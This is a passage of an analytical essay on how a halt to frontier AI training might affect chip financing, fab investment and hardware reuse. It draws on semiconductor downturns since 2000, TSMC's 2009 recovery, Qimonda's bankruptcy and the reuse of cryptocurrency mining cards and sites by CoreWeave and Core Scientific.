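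Permits and local opposition caused these delays, not limits on AI research. The delays are therefore better evidence about proposals to restrict data centers, such as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, than about a halt to training. A company that loses one site may send its chips to another, and would probably cut its chip orders only if it ran out of sites with enough power.

### Who pays for the chips

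The largest cloud companies pay for much of their data center construction with profits from other businesses, such as advertising, so they can change their plans quickly without a lender's approval. If managers expected a long halt, they could stop signing orders and postpone unbuilt sites within a quarter. A company unsure about a halt also has a reason to wait before committing to a building that will last for decades.

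Companies such as CoreWeave depend much more on debt. Lenders can refuse new loans almost at once, but the borrower must keep repaying the old ones. On November 5 CoreWeave's shares were down 9% and heading for a two-day loss of 18%. A fall like that makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, and it may also make lenders more cautious.

Money was still available after the September sell-off. SoftBank obtained an $11.87 billion loan for its investment in OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought, according to *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Loans of this size usually take weeks to arrange, so many lenders had probably decided before the essay appeared. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November, is stronger evidence because investors bought them two months after the company's own chief executive had called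 for slower progress.

Supplier finance is a third source of money. A chip maker may invest in a customer, lend to it or lease it the chips, which reduces the cash the customer needs up front. The chip maker can quickly stop making new deals, and would be under pressure to do so in a halt because it would be losing sales while holding a stake in customers whose prospects had worsened.

AI developers also sign long-term contracts to buy computing. Anthropic signed deals worth $517 billion in eleven months, according to *刚刚，暴跌11%，超级巨头利空突袭，日韩股市大跌* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of about $600 billion. It could cut any of this spending that is not yet under contract.

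| Source of money | What could stop within a quarter | What continues for years |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own cash | Unsigned orders and unbuilt sites | Signed orders and half-built sites |
| Debt | New loans and bonds | Repayment of existing loans |
| Supplier finance | New investments and leases | Payments on existing leases |
| Purchase commitments | New contracts | Minimum payments under signed contracts |

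Long contracts limit how much a slowdown would relieve AI developers financially. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that these companies have to pay for repeated rounds of research and for the computing that serves customers, and that a coordinated slowdown could ease the strain. But a developer that has already promised to pay for its chips saves little by leaving them idle.

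A contract also protects the seller only while the buyer can pay. If an AI developer failed during a halt, its cloud provider would lose the income but keep the chips, and would look for another renter. A legal ban on training might release a developer from its payments, depending on its contract. In either case, the main loss would be in later chip orders, since the installed chips would still work.

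### Pacing and the six-week training delay

The September fall is difficult to translate into an opinion about a binding halt. Let *L* be the share of their value that chip companies would lose if a halt happened, and let Δ*p* be the increase in the probability that investors assigned to one. Then, roughly,

fall in share prices ≈ Δ*p* × *L*

The chip index fell about 5.4 percentage points more than the wider market on September 14. That could mean investors had raised the probability of a halt by 9 percentage points, if they thought a halt would destroy 60% of chip companies' value, or by 18 points, if they thought it would destroy 30%. It could also mean that they ignored the possibility of a halt and expected a mild slowdown that would make chip companies worth 5.4% less. Share prices alone don't show which explanation is right, but Amodei's wording made a mild slowdown the more natural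 expectation.

Two interruptions to actual training are more direct evidence, though both were short. Yicai reported on August 19 that OpenAI was suspending frontier training for two weeks because its safety systems could not keep up. About a week later, Nvidia forecast 70% growth, and its shares rose 8.74% in a day. The two-week stop at one customer evidently did not worry Nvidia's investors much.

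Anthropic's interruption was longer. In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was prepared to extend it. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

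Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short compared with the time a chip order takes. Lotz reports no cancelled orders or idle chips, and there is little reason to expect any. During the delay, Anthropic could use the chips for experiments or customers. It still planned to train the model, so it would need them again as soon as the delay ended.

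## Chip factories in four downturns

Anthropic's six-week delay was far too short to affect the construction of a chip factory. Since 2000, however, chip demand has had four longer slumps, and each time manufacturers had to decide whether to keep building factories.

### Why chip investment moves in cycles

In East Asia, new fabs have reached volume production 28 to 32 months after construction began, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity*. American and European projects take longer, partly because few local builders have worked on a fab before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years as typical.

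A company therefore commits billions of dollars long before it knows what customers will want. Once the fab is running, most of its costs are fixed. The largest is depreciation, which spreads the price of the building and machines over several years. Let *K* be the number of wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a fab can process in a month, *u* its utilization, *p* the price of a wafer, *v* the cost of the materials in it and *F* the fixed costs per month. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after production costs, is then

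gross margin = 1 − *v*/*p* − *F*/(*pKu*)

Suppose a fab running at full capacity sells $100 million of wafers a month, with $40 million in fixed costs and $15 million in materials. Its gross margin is 45%. At 60% utilization the margin drops to 18%, and below about 47% utilization the fab loses money on production.

TSMC followed this pattern in 2009. In the first quarter it used less than 40% of its capacity and earned a gross margin of 18.9%. In the second quarter utilization passed 70% and the margin rose to 46.2%. In TSMC's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2009), the transcript of an investor call, finance chief Lora Ho said higher utilization added 48 percentage points to the margin, though other costs offset part of that gain.

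High fixed costs also make the industry's swings larger. In a boom, several companies order fabs at once, and the new capacity may arrive after demand has fallen. Owners keep running their fabs as long as the price of a wafer covers the cost of its materials, so prices fall further. The price drop is worst for memory chips, because buyers can easily switch between makers. Chip companies then stop ordering machines, and a few years later there may be too few fabs.

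In a downturn, stocks of unsold goods make orders fall further than sales. In TSMC's *Q1 FY2009 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), Rick Tsai, then chief executive, said that in the last quarter of 2008 American consumption of electronics was about 8% lower than a year earlier and shipments of electronics about 10% lower. Chip shipments were down about 20%, and shipments from foundries, which make chips that other companies design, were down 30% to 40%. Companies at every stage were using up stock instead of reordering. Orders came back quickly once the stock ran low, because people had never stopped buying electronics.

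### The four slumps compared

Each fall in the table is measured from the best year before the slump to the worst year in it. Sales of chip-making equipment stand in for capital spending, although they leave out land and buildings. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and NAND is the flash memory that stores files. Process generations are named in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes.

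| Downturn | Fall in chip sales | Fall in equipment sales | Use of plants | Projects delayed or cut | Year sales passed the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 32% | 59% | TSMC used about half its lines | Intel paused Fab 24 in Ireland | Chips 2004, equipment 2017 |
| 2008–09 | 11% | 63% | TSMC used less than 40% of capacity | Chip makers closed more than 20 fabs, by TSMC's estimate | Chips 2010, equipment 2011 |
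| 2019 | 12% | 7% | SK Hynix cut NAND production by about 15% | SK Hynix reconsidered when to equip two fabs | Chips 2021, equipment 2020 |
| 2022–23 | 8% | 1% | Micron cut memory production by nearly 30% | TSMC postponed 7-nanometer lines in Kaohsiung | Chips 2024, equipment 2024 |

After the dot-com boom, sales of chipmaking equipment fell from $47.7 billion in 2000 to $28.1 billion in 2001 (Semiconductor Digest, 2002), and to about $20 billion in 2002. They were still below their 2000 peak in 2016 and passed it in 2017, according to *2017 equipment and devices revenues shatter records but mixed results for materials* by SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. This slow recovery overstates the loss of capacity. The industry was moving to wafers with more than twice the area, so a dollar of equipment could produce more chips, and chip sales had recovered by 2004.

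The 2008–09 downturn was steeper at first and much shorter. In January 2009, chip sales were 28.6% lower than a year earlier (*Semiconductor sales down 28.6 pct in January*, 2009). By December they were back to $22.4 billion a month (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009*, 2010), about the same as in December 2007. Equipment sales then rose 148% in 2010, a record increase according to SEMI (2011).

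In the two later slumps, chip sales fell about as much as in 2008–09, but equipment sales hardly fell. The slump of 2019 was mostly in memory, where revenue dropped 32.7% because of a glut of DRAM, according to Gartner (2020). SEMI (2020) reported that equipment sales fell 44% in South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, and rose 68% in Taiwan. TSMC was then preparing new processes for phone and computer processors. Equipment sales outside Taiwan fell about 22%.

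China played a similar role in 2023. Its purchases of chipmaking equipment rose 29% to $36.6 billion, while South Korea's fell 7%, according to Printed Electronics Now's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Slip in 2023* (2024). Sales outside China fell by about 12%. Chinese companies were buying machines before American, Dutch and Japanese export controls tightened, and their government wanted a domestic chip industry whatever the state of the market. In both years, buyers with their own reasons to invest almost made up for the customers who stopped buying. SEMI (2023) did not foresee this in July 2023, when it forecast equipment sales of $87 billion for the year. The total was $106.3 billion.

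### TSMC in 2009

TSMC's fabs were running near full capacity in the third quarter of 2008, according to its *Third-Quarter 2008 Earnings Conference Call* (2008). Two quarters later, its revenue was 54.8% lower than a year earlier, though TSMC (2009) still reported a small profit. The company spent only $166 million on new buildings and equipment that quarter and planned to spend $1.5 billion over the year, down from $1.89 billion in 2008.

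TSMC also dismissed hundreds of employees, whom it classed as poor performers, according to CENS's Taiwanese business report *Change at TSMC Top Management Arouses Concern*. In April, TSMC offered extra severance pay to everyone who had left since December and called this its final decision. A month later, Morris Chang, the founder and chairman, reversed that decision. He called the dismissals "regrettable" and asked all the former employees to return, according to Shen's *TSMC chairman asks all laid-off employees to return*. In June, the board made Chang, who was 77, chief executive again in place of Tsai.

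Chang raised the 2009 spending plan to about $1.9 billion that month despite an expected drop in revenue, Sung and Shen reported in *TSMC increases 2009 capex to US$1.9 billion, says CEO*. At the end of July he raised it to $2.3 billion. TSMC eventually spent $2.67 billion in 2009 and planned to spend $4.8 billion in 2010 (TSMC, 2010).

The market outlook gave Chang little reason for confidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association had forecast sales of $195.6 billion in 2009 and only $221.9 billion by 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Semicon Industry Group Sees Hope After 2009*. Actual sales in 2009 were $226.3 billion, more than the association had forecast for 2011. In July 2009, Chang was still predicting that the foundry market would shrink by 19% or 20% that year. He said he was spending more because TSMC's own forecast of demand had improved, and because he wanted the company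 to plan for slightly lower utilization, so that it would have spare capacity and not have to turn customers away.

Chang's decision was less risky than it can appear. Orders had been recovering since late January, and revenue rose 87.9% between the first quarter and the second. Tsai had also protected much of what TSMC would need. Work on its newest fab had continued throughout the slump, and in spring 2009, just after the company had dismissed other staff, he was hiring 30% more engineers to develop new processes.

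When orders returned, the new fab's clean rooms, the dust-free halls where machines process wafers, needed only equipment. Tsai expected the first machines to arrive in the same quarter TSMC ordered them. TSMC's quarterly capital spending rose from $166 million to $1.3 billion by the end of the year, and chips from the new 40-nanometer process rose from 1% to 9% of wafer revenue. In January 2010, Chang expected nearly every TSMC fab to be full and said the company was short of advanced capacity.

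This is the fastest restart among the four slumps, and it gives some support to the overhang argument. A finished building without machines is latent capacity that its owner can bring into use within a year if the machines are available. They were available in 2009 because most other chip makers had stopped buying them. The most complicated machines now take longer to build, and after an AI halt all the chip makers might order at the same time. TSMC also finished its building because it expected demand to return soon, and it might not finish one during a halt with no end date.

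The company had followed a milder version of this policy in 2001. It froze hiring but kept its Taiwanese employees, even though it was using only about half its lines, according to the Taipei Times (2001). Its American subsidiary WaferTech laid off 324 people that year and began recalling some of them in November, when orders picked up.

### Qimonda's bankruptcy

TSMC had nearly $7 billion in cash and short-term investments during the worst quarter of 2009. Qimonda, a German DRAM maker, was almost out of money. The chip company Infineon had split it off in 2006, shortly before a glut pushed memory prices below Qimonda's costs. Qimonda, which employed about 12,000 people, filed for insolvency in January 2009 after talks failed on a rescue funded by Infineon, the state of Saxony and a Portuguese lender.

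Companies that made other kinds of chips bought Qimonda's machines. Texas Instruments bought the equipment from the fab in Richmond, Virginia, for $172.5 million and moved it to a fab building in Texas that had been empty for about three years. There it makes analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage. The Dresden fab was idle until 2011, when Infineon bought the clean rooms and equipment for about €100 million to make chips that control electric power. A packaging plant in Portugal survived under a new name.

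The Japanese memory maker Elpida hired some of Qimonda's designers in Munich, but most employees had to leave DRAM because no one in Germany still made it on a large scale. Qimonda's patents and documents stayed useful for longer. Roughly a decade later, the Chinese company CXMT used them to help develop its first DRAM, and it also recruited engineers with experience at other memory makers.

Qimonda's clean rooms and machines survived, but returning the plants to DRAM production would have required newer equipment and a new team. Analog and power chips can use older machines than advanced memory or processors. After a long AI halt, a fab that had moved to such products would therefore be slow to return to making accelerators.

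### Research that continued during the slumps

Chip makers generally cut production and construction before they cut research. TSMC's revenue fell 11.2% in 2009, but its research spending fell only about 0.5%, according to its annual report, TSMC (2010). Its total capacity grew 6%.

The company made working test chips with its 28-nanometer process early that year and continued research on the next process, at 20 nanometers. It also tested extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print finer patterns. Fabs now depend on that technique to make the most advanced accelerators. Development of the technique continued through two recessions before it reached mass production in 2019.

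Researchers also helped TSMC restart production. The 40-nanometer process was producing too many faulty chips, so three research directors and their staff joined the factory engineers. The average yield, the share of chips that work, roughly doubled in three months. Chang said such help would have been hard to find if TSMC had not been expanding its research staff.

New processes arrived during the other slumps too. In 2001–02 the industry was introducing larger wafers and the 130-nanometer generation. TSMC prepared its 5-nanometer process during 2019 and began volume production with its 3-nanometer process at the end of 2022, as demand for phones and computers fell. A process takes years to develop, so a company that stops research during a slump may have nothing new to sell when customers return.

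The first year or two of an AI halt would probably not interrupt this work. Better chips would then be available when the halt ended, even if manufacturers had made few of them. The slumps support this part of the overhang argument fairly well. A longer halt would be more likely to interrupt the work. Phone makers paid for much of the early production on the 5- and 3-nanometer processes, but if AI developers stopped placing large orders, phone and computer makers would have to bear more of the cost of the next process, and they might prefer to wait.

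### The memory cuts of 2022–23 and the later shortage

When demand for phones and computers fell in 2022, memory makers had large stocks of unsold chips. They cut production and ordered less equipment, and three years later customers could not buy enough memory. The order of events suggests the cuts helped cause the shortage, but AI demand also surged in between.

NAND and DRAM offer a rough test because manufacturers' spending on equipment for them diverged. In December 2023, SEMI expected spending on NAND equipment to fall 49% that year, to $8.8 billion, and to recover only to $10.7 billion in 2024. It expected spending on DRAM equipment to rise slightly in both years. If NAND spending had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have been about $15 billion higher than forecast over the two years. If the cuts were the main cause of scarcity, NAND should have become much scarcer than DRAM.

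Goldman Sachs estimated that in 2026 supply would fall short of demand by 4.9% for DRAM and 4.2% for NAND, the largest gaps since 2011, according to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report attributes the strain mainly to AI servers, which need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an accelerator. HBM takes up wafers that could otherwise become ordinary memory. The gap for HBM was 5.1%, and SK Hynix and Micron had already sold all they could make in 2026.

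AI demand therefore explains most of the DRAM shortage, and the earlier cuts probably contributed more to the NAND shortage. The comparison cannot separate the two causes precisely. Some DRAM spending went to HBM, so investment in ordinary memory may have fallen even though the total was flat. The gaps are also only 4% or 5%, and without the cuts manufacturers might have had enough extra capacity to fill them.

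A halt could bring a similar delay between cuts and shortage. If chip makers cancelled fabs in its first year, the missing capacity might not become a problem until two or three years later, perhaps just as frontier training resumed.

### Fabs that depend on AI

The four slumps are an imperfect guide to an AI pause, partly because the chip market has changed. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles the industry's sales figures, expects chip sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026 and about $2.6 trillion in 2027. It attributes the latest increase in its 2026 forecast mainly to memory for AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). The rest of the industry is weak, and Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI absorbs resources as non-AI semiconductors face prolonged downturn*, reports economist Duncan Meldrum's warning that growth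 concentrated in AI puts more pressure on the broader chip market.

In 2009 the recovery came from many kinds of customer at once. TSMC's wafer sales for phones, computers and consumer electronics each grew by roughly 100% or more in a single quarter. Fabs that lost AI orders in 2027 would have fewer other sources of demand. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that customers outside AI have little interest in more expensive chips, and that much of the technology in AI processors is of little use to them. He also thought AI progress might be stalling. Later models disproved this, but his point about other customers does not depend on it.

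Kumar's argument applies better to new fabs than to existing ones. An advanced fab can make phone processors as well as accelerators, and once its owner has paid for the machines, even low-priced orders may be worth taking. Memory makers could move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, which is scarce, but the shortage is only about 5%, so a halt that removed a tenth of DRAM demand would turn it into a glut.

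Chip makers received a record $48.84 billion of equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). That is slightly more than they bought in all of 2000, before adjusting for inflation. Most of these machines would go into use and add capacity even if a halt began soon afterwards.

TSMC has been more cautious than its customers. Its capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while cloud companies were rapidly increasing theirs, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC's spending rose to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster". He had spent months questioning TSMC's customers,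 and their customers, about that demand.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks this caution is rational for TSMC and expensive for everyone else. TSMC has to keep paying for its fabs if demand disappears, but the cloud companies lose sales if demand exceeds supply. Thompson believes TSMC will build more only if Samsung or Intel becomes a serious competitor.

The first orders cancelled in a halt would only shorten TSMC's queue, but a company that invested carefully during a boom would probably stop building quickly when the law removed some of its customers. Wei says TSMC's spending in 2026 will add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the new capacity coming in 2028 and 2029. If a three-year halt began in January 2027, TSMC could therefore end it with more capacity than it had at the start. But it would lack the fabs it would otherwise have begun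 during the halt, so chip supply could be tight for several years afterwards.

Governments might keep some projects going. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants to build and equip fabs, and companies generally receive the money as they reach agreed stages. A half-built fab with a grant is more likely to be finished than one without. China's purchases in 2023 are a stronger precedent, because they rose during a slump and by enough to change the world total. Public money can also arrive too late or be too small, as Qimonda's case shows. An American government that had just restricted frontier training might still pay for fabs, since it would want a domestic supply of chips for other purposes.

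Chipmakers cannot quickly gain experienced workers by spending more money. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled people will limit how fast AI chip manufacturing can grow over the next decade. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to yield more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing by 2034, although they consider a large expansion plausible. Eastland and Smillie report in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival* that the shortage already threatens to delay new fabs in the United States. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds that fabs often have more trouble finding people with the particular skills they need, and keeping them in demanding jobs, than they have with formal education.

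If skilled labor limits growth even during a boom, chip makers could not make up for a long halt just by spending more afterward. They would need to keep their technicians and builders employed during the halt, or train new ones. When Chang asked TSMC's former employees to come back in 2009, most had been gone for less than six months.

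## Graphics cards and mining sites after the cryptocurrency crashes

On September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum changed its software and stopped paying people to run graphics cards. This is the closest precedent for a law that ends one use of a chip overnight, because a rule change removed a group of customers, whereas in the four slumps described above customers chose to buy fewer chips.

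### Why miners bought graphics cards

Ethereum keeps a shared record of payments. Until the switch, people called miners competed to add the next block of transactions by using computers to guess numbers until one passed a test. The winner received new coins, called ether. Each guess required reading scattered pieces of a file several gigabytes in size, so a miner's speed depended mostly on memory. Graphics cards for video games have very fast memory, and one card could make tens of millions of guesses a second. Ten cards earned ten times as much, so miners filled warehouses with them.

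Since the switch, the software has chosen who adds each block from among the ether owners who have locked up coins as a deposit, and an ordinary computer is enough for the work. A few smaller currencies still paid for guesses, but together they paid only a few percent of what Ethereum had. So many miners moved to them at once that most would have lost money at ordinary electricity prices.

### The crash of 2018

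Falling prices alone caused the first collapse. Ether fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to less than $100 in December, and many miners could no longer cover their electricity bills. The network's total speed fell from almost 300 trillion guesses a second in August to about 150 trillion early in 2019. If a typical card made 30 million guesses a second, miners had switched off about five million cards.

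Shops and card makers had ordered heavily for the boom and now held large stocks of older models. Nvidia stopped shipping its mid-range cards for a time so that these businesses could sell their stock (Zacks, *NVIDIA NVDA Q3 Earnings Miss Estimates Guidance Bleak*). Nvidia forecast revenue of about $2.7 billion for the next quarter, when Wall Street had expected $3.4 billion (Electronic Design, *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*). Its shares fell by as much as 19% after the forecast (Kelleher 2018, *Nvidia’s Stock Plunges as Much as 19% as ‘Crypto Hangover’ Weighs on*), and its revenue for that quarter was only $2.2 billion.

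Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that the company was counting on "volume to be elastic with pricing", Tech Monitor reported, meaning that he expected lower prices to bring in more buyers. But the inventory took longer to sell than Nvidia had planned, according to Peddie in *Nvidia’s Q3 FY19 results*. Customers might also need many months to respond to lower prices for chips freed by a halt, which weakens the earlier calculation of who would use them.

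Ethereum's total mining speed did not return to its old peak until late 2020, when a rising ether price made mining profitable again. It then more than tripled in about 18 months. Some miners probably brought old cards out of storage, but most of that growth must have come from new ones, because the total rose far above the old peak.

### The crash of 2022

Nvidia's sales of gaming cards fell before Ethereum's switch. They were $2.04 billion in the quarter ending July 31, 2022, down 44% from the previous quarter, according to The Block's *Nvidia misses on Q2 earnings as gaming revenue plunges 33%*. NVIDIA (2022) announced about $1.32 billion of charges, mainly for inventory it no longer expected to sell.

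Miners were still running most of their cards at the time. Ethereum's developers had been planning the switch away from mining for years, so a miner who bought a card that summer would have had only weeks to earn back its price, but those who already owned cards had good reason to run them until the last day. Just before the switch, miners were still making about 900 trillion guesses a second across the network, roughly four-fifths of the peak in May. If a government announced an AI halt well in advance, chip orders could fall in the same way while data centers stayed busy.

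The size of the effect is uncertain, because the price of ether had also fallen by more than three-quarters since November 2021 and people were buying fewer computers after the pandemic. Huang blamed the wider economy and did not mention mining. Nvidia's explanations deserve some caution, because in May 2022 the American financial regulator, the SEC (2022), found that the company had failed to tell investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming growth in two quarters of its 2018 financial year. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Even an open company would have had difficulty measuring mining's contribution, since miners bought the same cards as gamers, often from the same shops.

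Nobody counted the cards that stopped mining on September 15, but their number can be estimated from the network's total of 900 trillion guesses a second. If the average card made 60 million guesses a second, there were 15 million cards. If they were mostly older cards making 30 million, there were about 30 million, and if they were mostly the best common cards making 100 million, there were about nine million. Specialised Ethereum machines made some of the guesses, so the true number of cards would be lower in each case. Miners had spent roughly $15 billion on graphics cards since the start of 2021, enough to buy 15 million at $1,000 each, so the estimate of 15 million is plausible.

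Prices of used graphics cards fell steeply. The RTX 3080, which Nvidia had launched at $699, sold second-hand for well over $1,200 in January 2022 and about $600 that autumn. Gamers could now afford cards that miners had priced them out of, but these used cards also competed with new ones.

| | 2018–19 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarterly gaming revenue | $0.95 billion, 47% below its peak | $1.57 billion, 57% below its peak |
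| First charge for unsold stock | $57 million | About $1.32 billion |
| Quarters with gaming revenue below the year before | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia's research spending in that financial year | Up 32% | Up 39% |
| Next generation of gaming cards | September 2018 | October 2022 |

In both crashes, the glut of graphics cards depressed sales for about a year, but Nvidia did not cut research. It slowed the growth of its operating expenses but still expected them to rise by more than 30% in 2022, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results*. There is also no sign of a long delay to new designs. The 2018 generation went on sale in the quarter when the glut appeared, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q3 FY 2019 Results*, and the next two followed at intervals of about two years.

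Nvidia could afford this because its data-center business was growing. NVIDIA (2022) reported that data-center revenue rose 61% to $3.81 billion in the quarter when gaming revenue collapsed. In an AI pause, the data-center business would lose customers, and gaming is now much too small a market to pay for Nvidia's research. Unlike Nvidia, Intel quit. It introduced a Bitcoin-mining chip in June 2022 and cancelled the line the following April. A chip maker may therefore keep designing through a crash if it has other large customers for the same technology, but may stop within a year if it has none.

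### What the idle cards could do

Bitcoin miners use specialized machines instead of graphics cards. The chips in these machines can do only the calculation that Bitcoin mining requires, so they have no value for AI, and the count of idle cards above excludes them. When a machine no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity, its owner can sell it to a miner with cheaper power or scrap it.

Graphics cards are much more flexible, but no developer is known to have trained a frontier model on the ones that stopped mining Ethereum. If there were 15 million of them and the average card could do 20 trillion of the calculations used in AI per second, together they would have had the raw speed of about 300,000 H100s, far more than any developer was using to train a single model.

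Limited memory was one reason these cards were hard to use for language models. Most had between 6 and 12 gigabytes. A fairly small language model, with seven billion adjustable numbers, needs 14 gigabytes if each number takes two bytes. Training it takes about 16 bytes per number, or 112 gigabytes, because the computer also has to store corrections and running averages. A developer would have to spread the training of even this small model over a dozen ten-gigabyte cards.

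Those cards would then have to exchange data constantly. A mining card receives a short piece of data and occasionally sends back a correct guess, so miners usually attached each one through a slow connection that carried about one gigabyte a second or less. Sending 14 gigabytes through it would take at least 14 seconds. Nvidia's A100, a data-center accelerator of the same period, could send that much to a neighboring one in about a twentieth of a second. During training, chips may exchange this amount after every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps. An owner could move the cards into computers with faster connections, but would have to buy those computers and a network to join them.

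Errors also matter much more in training than in mining. A miner loses almost nothing from a wrong guess, and if one card stops, the others go on earning. In training, the failure of a single part can stop the entire job, according to CoreWeave's 2025 *Prospectus*. Most gaming cards also lack the error-correcting memory of data-center accelerators. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software was another obstacle. It forbids use in data centers except for cryptocurrency mining, so a company could legally mine with a warehouse of gaming cards but not rent them out for AI.

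The most useful cards for AI were those with a lot of memory, such as the RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes. Hobbyists and small companies could use them to run language models or small experiments. Many 8- and 10-gigabyte cards could run the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developers had released three weeks before Ethereum's switch. Older AMD cards had been popular with miners but had poor support in AI software. Nvidia had also sold some cards made for mining that had no video output, so gamers could not use them either.

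### How CoreWeave changed from mining to AI

CoreWeave began with three commodities traders who mined cryptocurrency as a hobby in a New Jersey data center, according to Fortune (2024). They turned the hobby into a business, mining Ethereum on Nvidia cards, and then looked for ways to rent the cards out. One early customer wanted to run an AI model for a text adventure game, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on big cloud*. The founders found that few suppliers offered large numbers of graphics processors to customers whose needs rose and fell quickly.

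CoreWeave was already renting out computing power when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining. It stopped mining on September 30, 2022, two weeks after the switch. Mining brought in $9.7 million that year, 38% of the company's revenue, and the cloud business brought in $15.8 million. The company wrote off $4.5 million of mining assets.

Its growth afterwards came from new equipment.

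| End of year | Graphics processors | Power in use | Equipment purchases that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts | $72 million |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts | $2.9 billion |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts | $8.7 billion |

Even if CoreWeave had kept all 17,000 processors it owned at the end of 2022, they would have made up only 7% of its stock two years later. Their share of its computing capacity would have been even smaller, because most of the newer chips were H100s or close relatives. Some of the 17,000 had probably never been used for mining. Electrical power per processor also rose from about 590 watts to 1,440, so a room full of mining cards could not hold the same number of new accelerators without more power.

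CoreWeave did carry over paying cloud customers and staff who knew how to run thousands of processors, neither of which appears in a count of chips. It also had a partnership with Nvidia, which Runtime says helped it obtain scarce chips just as mining ended. This experience is hard to quantify, but it probably saved the company many months when demand for AI took off after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. CoreWeave could not have used that lead if Nvidia had stopped making new accelerators.

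### How Core Scientific converted its mining sites

Core Scientific mined Bitcoin with machines that were useless for AI, but its sites had large grid connections. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after its power costs rose and the price of Bitcoin fell by about three-quarters in a year. It kept mining while it renegotiated its debts, and left bankruptcy in January 2024 with most of its sites still running.

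That June, Core Scientific signed a 12-year contract to provide CoreWeave with 200 megawatts. After two expansions, the deal covered about 590 megawatts at six sites and was worth $10.2 billion, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum, but its post-Merge AI focus now has it* (2025). In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion, as Weiss (2025) reported in *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the sale that October.

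Converting the mining sites took longer than signing the contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, more than two years after the first deal, Core Scientific was charging customers for 485 megawatts and earned $215.4 million from hosting their equipment, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Hosting then supplied 92% of its revenue, and the company planned to stop mining by the end of the year, according to Chowdhary's *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (2026). Mining made a gross loss of $7.5 million in the quarter, while hosting had a margin of 60%, according to 채's *채굴은 750만 달러 매출총손실, 임대는 마진 60%…코어사이언티픽이 채굴을 버리는 이유* (2026).

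Bitcoin machines can run in a simple warehouse with large fans. AI accelerators need racks that hold and power much more equipment in the same space, usually with liquid cooling, and a fast network. CoreWeave estimates in its prospectus that a single cluster of 32,000 processors may need 600 miles of fibre cable and 80,000 connections. Reusing old mining sites mainly avoided the wait for land and grid connections. These were valuable enough that in August 2026 Core Scientific bought another company for about $444 million to get more power, according to Insider Monkey's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Just Spent $444 Million on More Power*.

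Former mining sites supplied a much larger share of CoreWeave's later capacity than former mining chips did. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had contracts for about 1.3 gigawatts of power, including more than 500 megawatts from Core Scientific. That is almost 40%, compared with at most 7% for the chips, although much of the contracted power was not yet in use.

This supports the overhang argument for sites and power. They survived a crash and a bankruptcy, and their next user could install better chips. Once a site is ready, new capacity can be added quickly. CoreWeave says it has put the newest chips into service as little as two weeks after delivery, though installation typically takes three months. But Core Scientific kept its sites partly because it could still mine Bitcoin between the crash and the CoreWeave deal. In an AI halt, an owner would need some other income to pay for a large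 grid connection, and Bitcoin mining would be a poor source of it at 2026 prices.

### Who could buy accelerators during a halt

Gamers bought most of the cards that were worth reselling after the two crashes, but they cannot provide a similar resale market for data-center accelerators. An H100 has no display output, and only a small part of the chip can render graphics. The most common version fits only on a special circuit board that holds eight, and each uses up to 700 watts. Newer accelerators are often sold in complete liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a ton.

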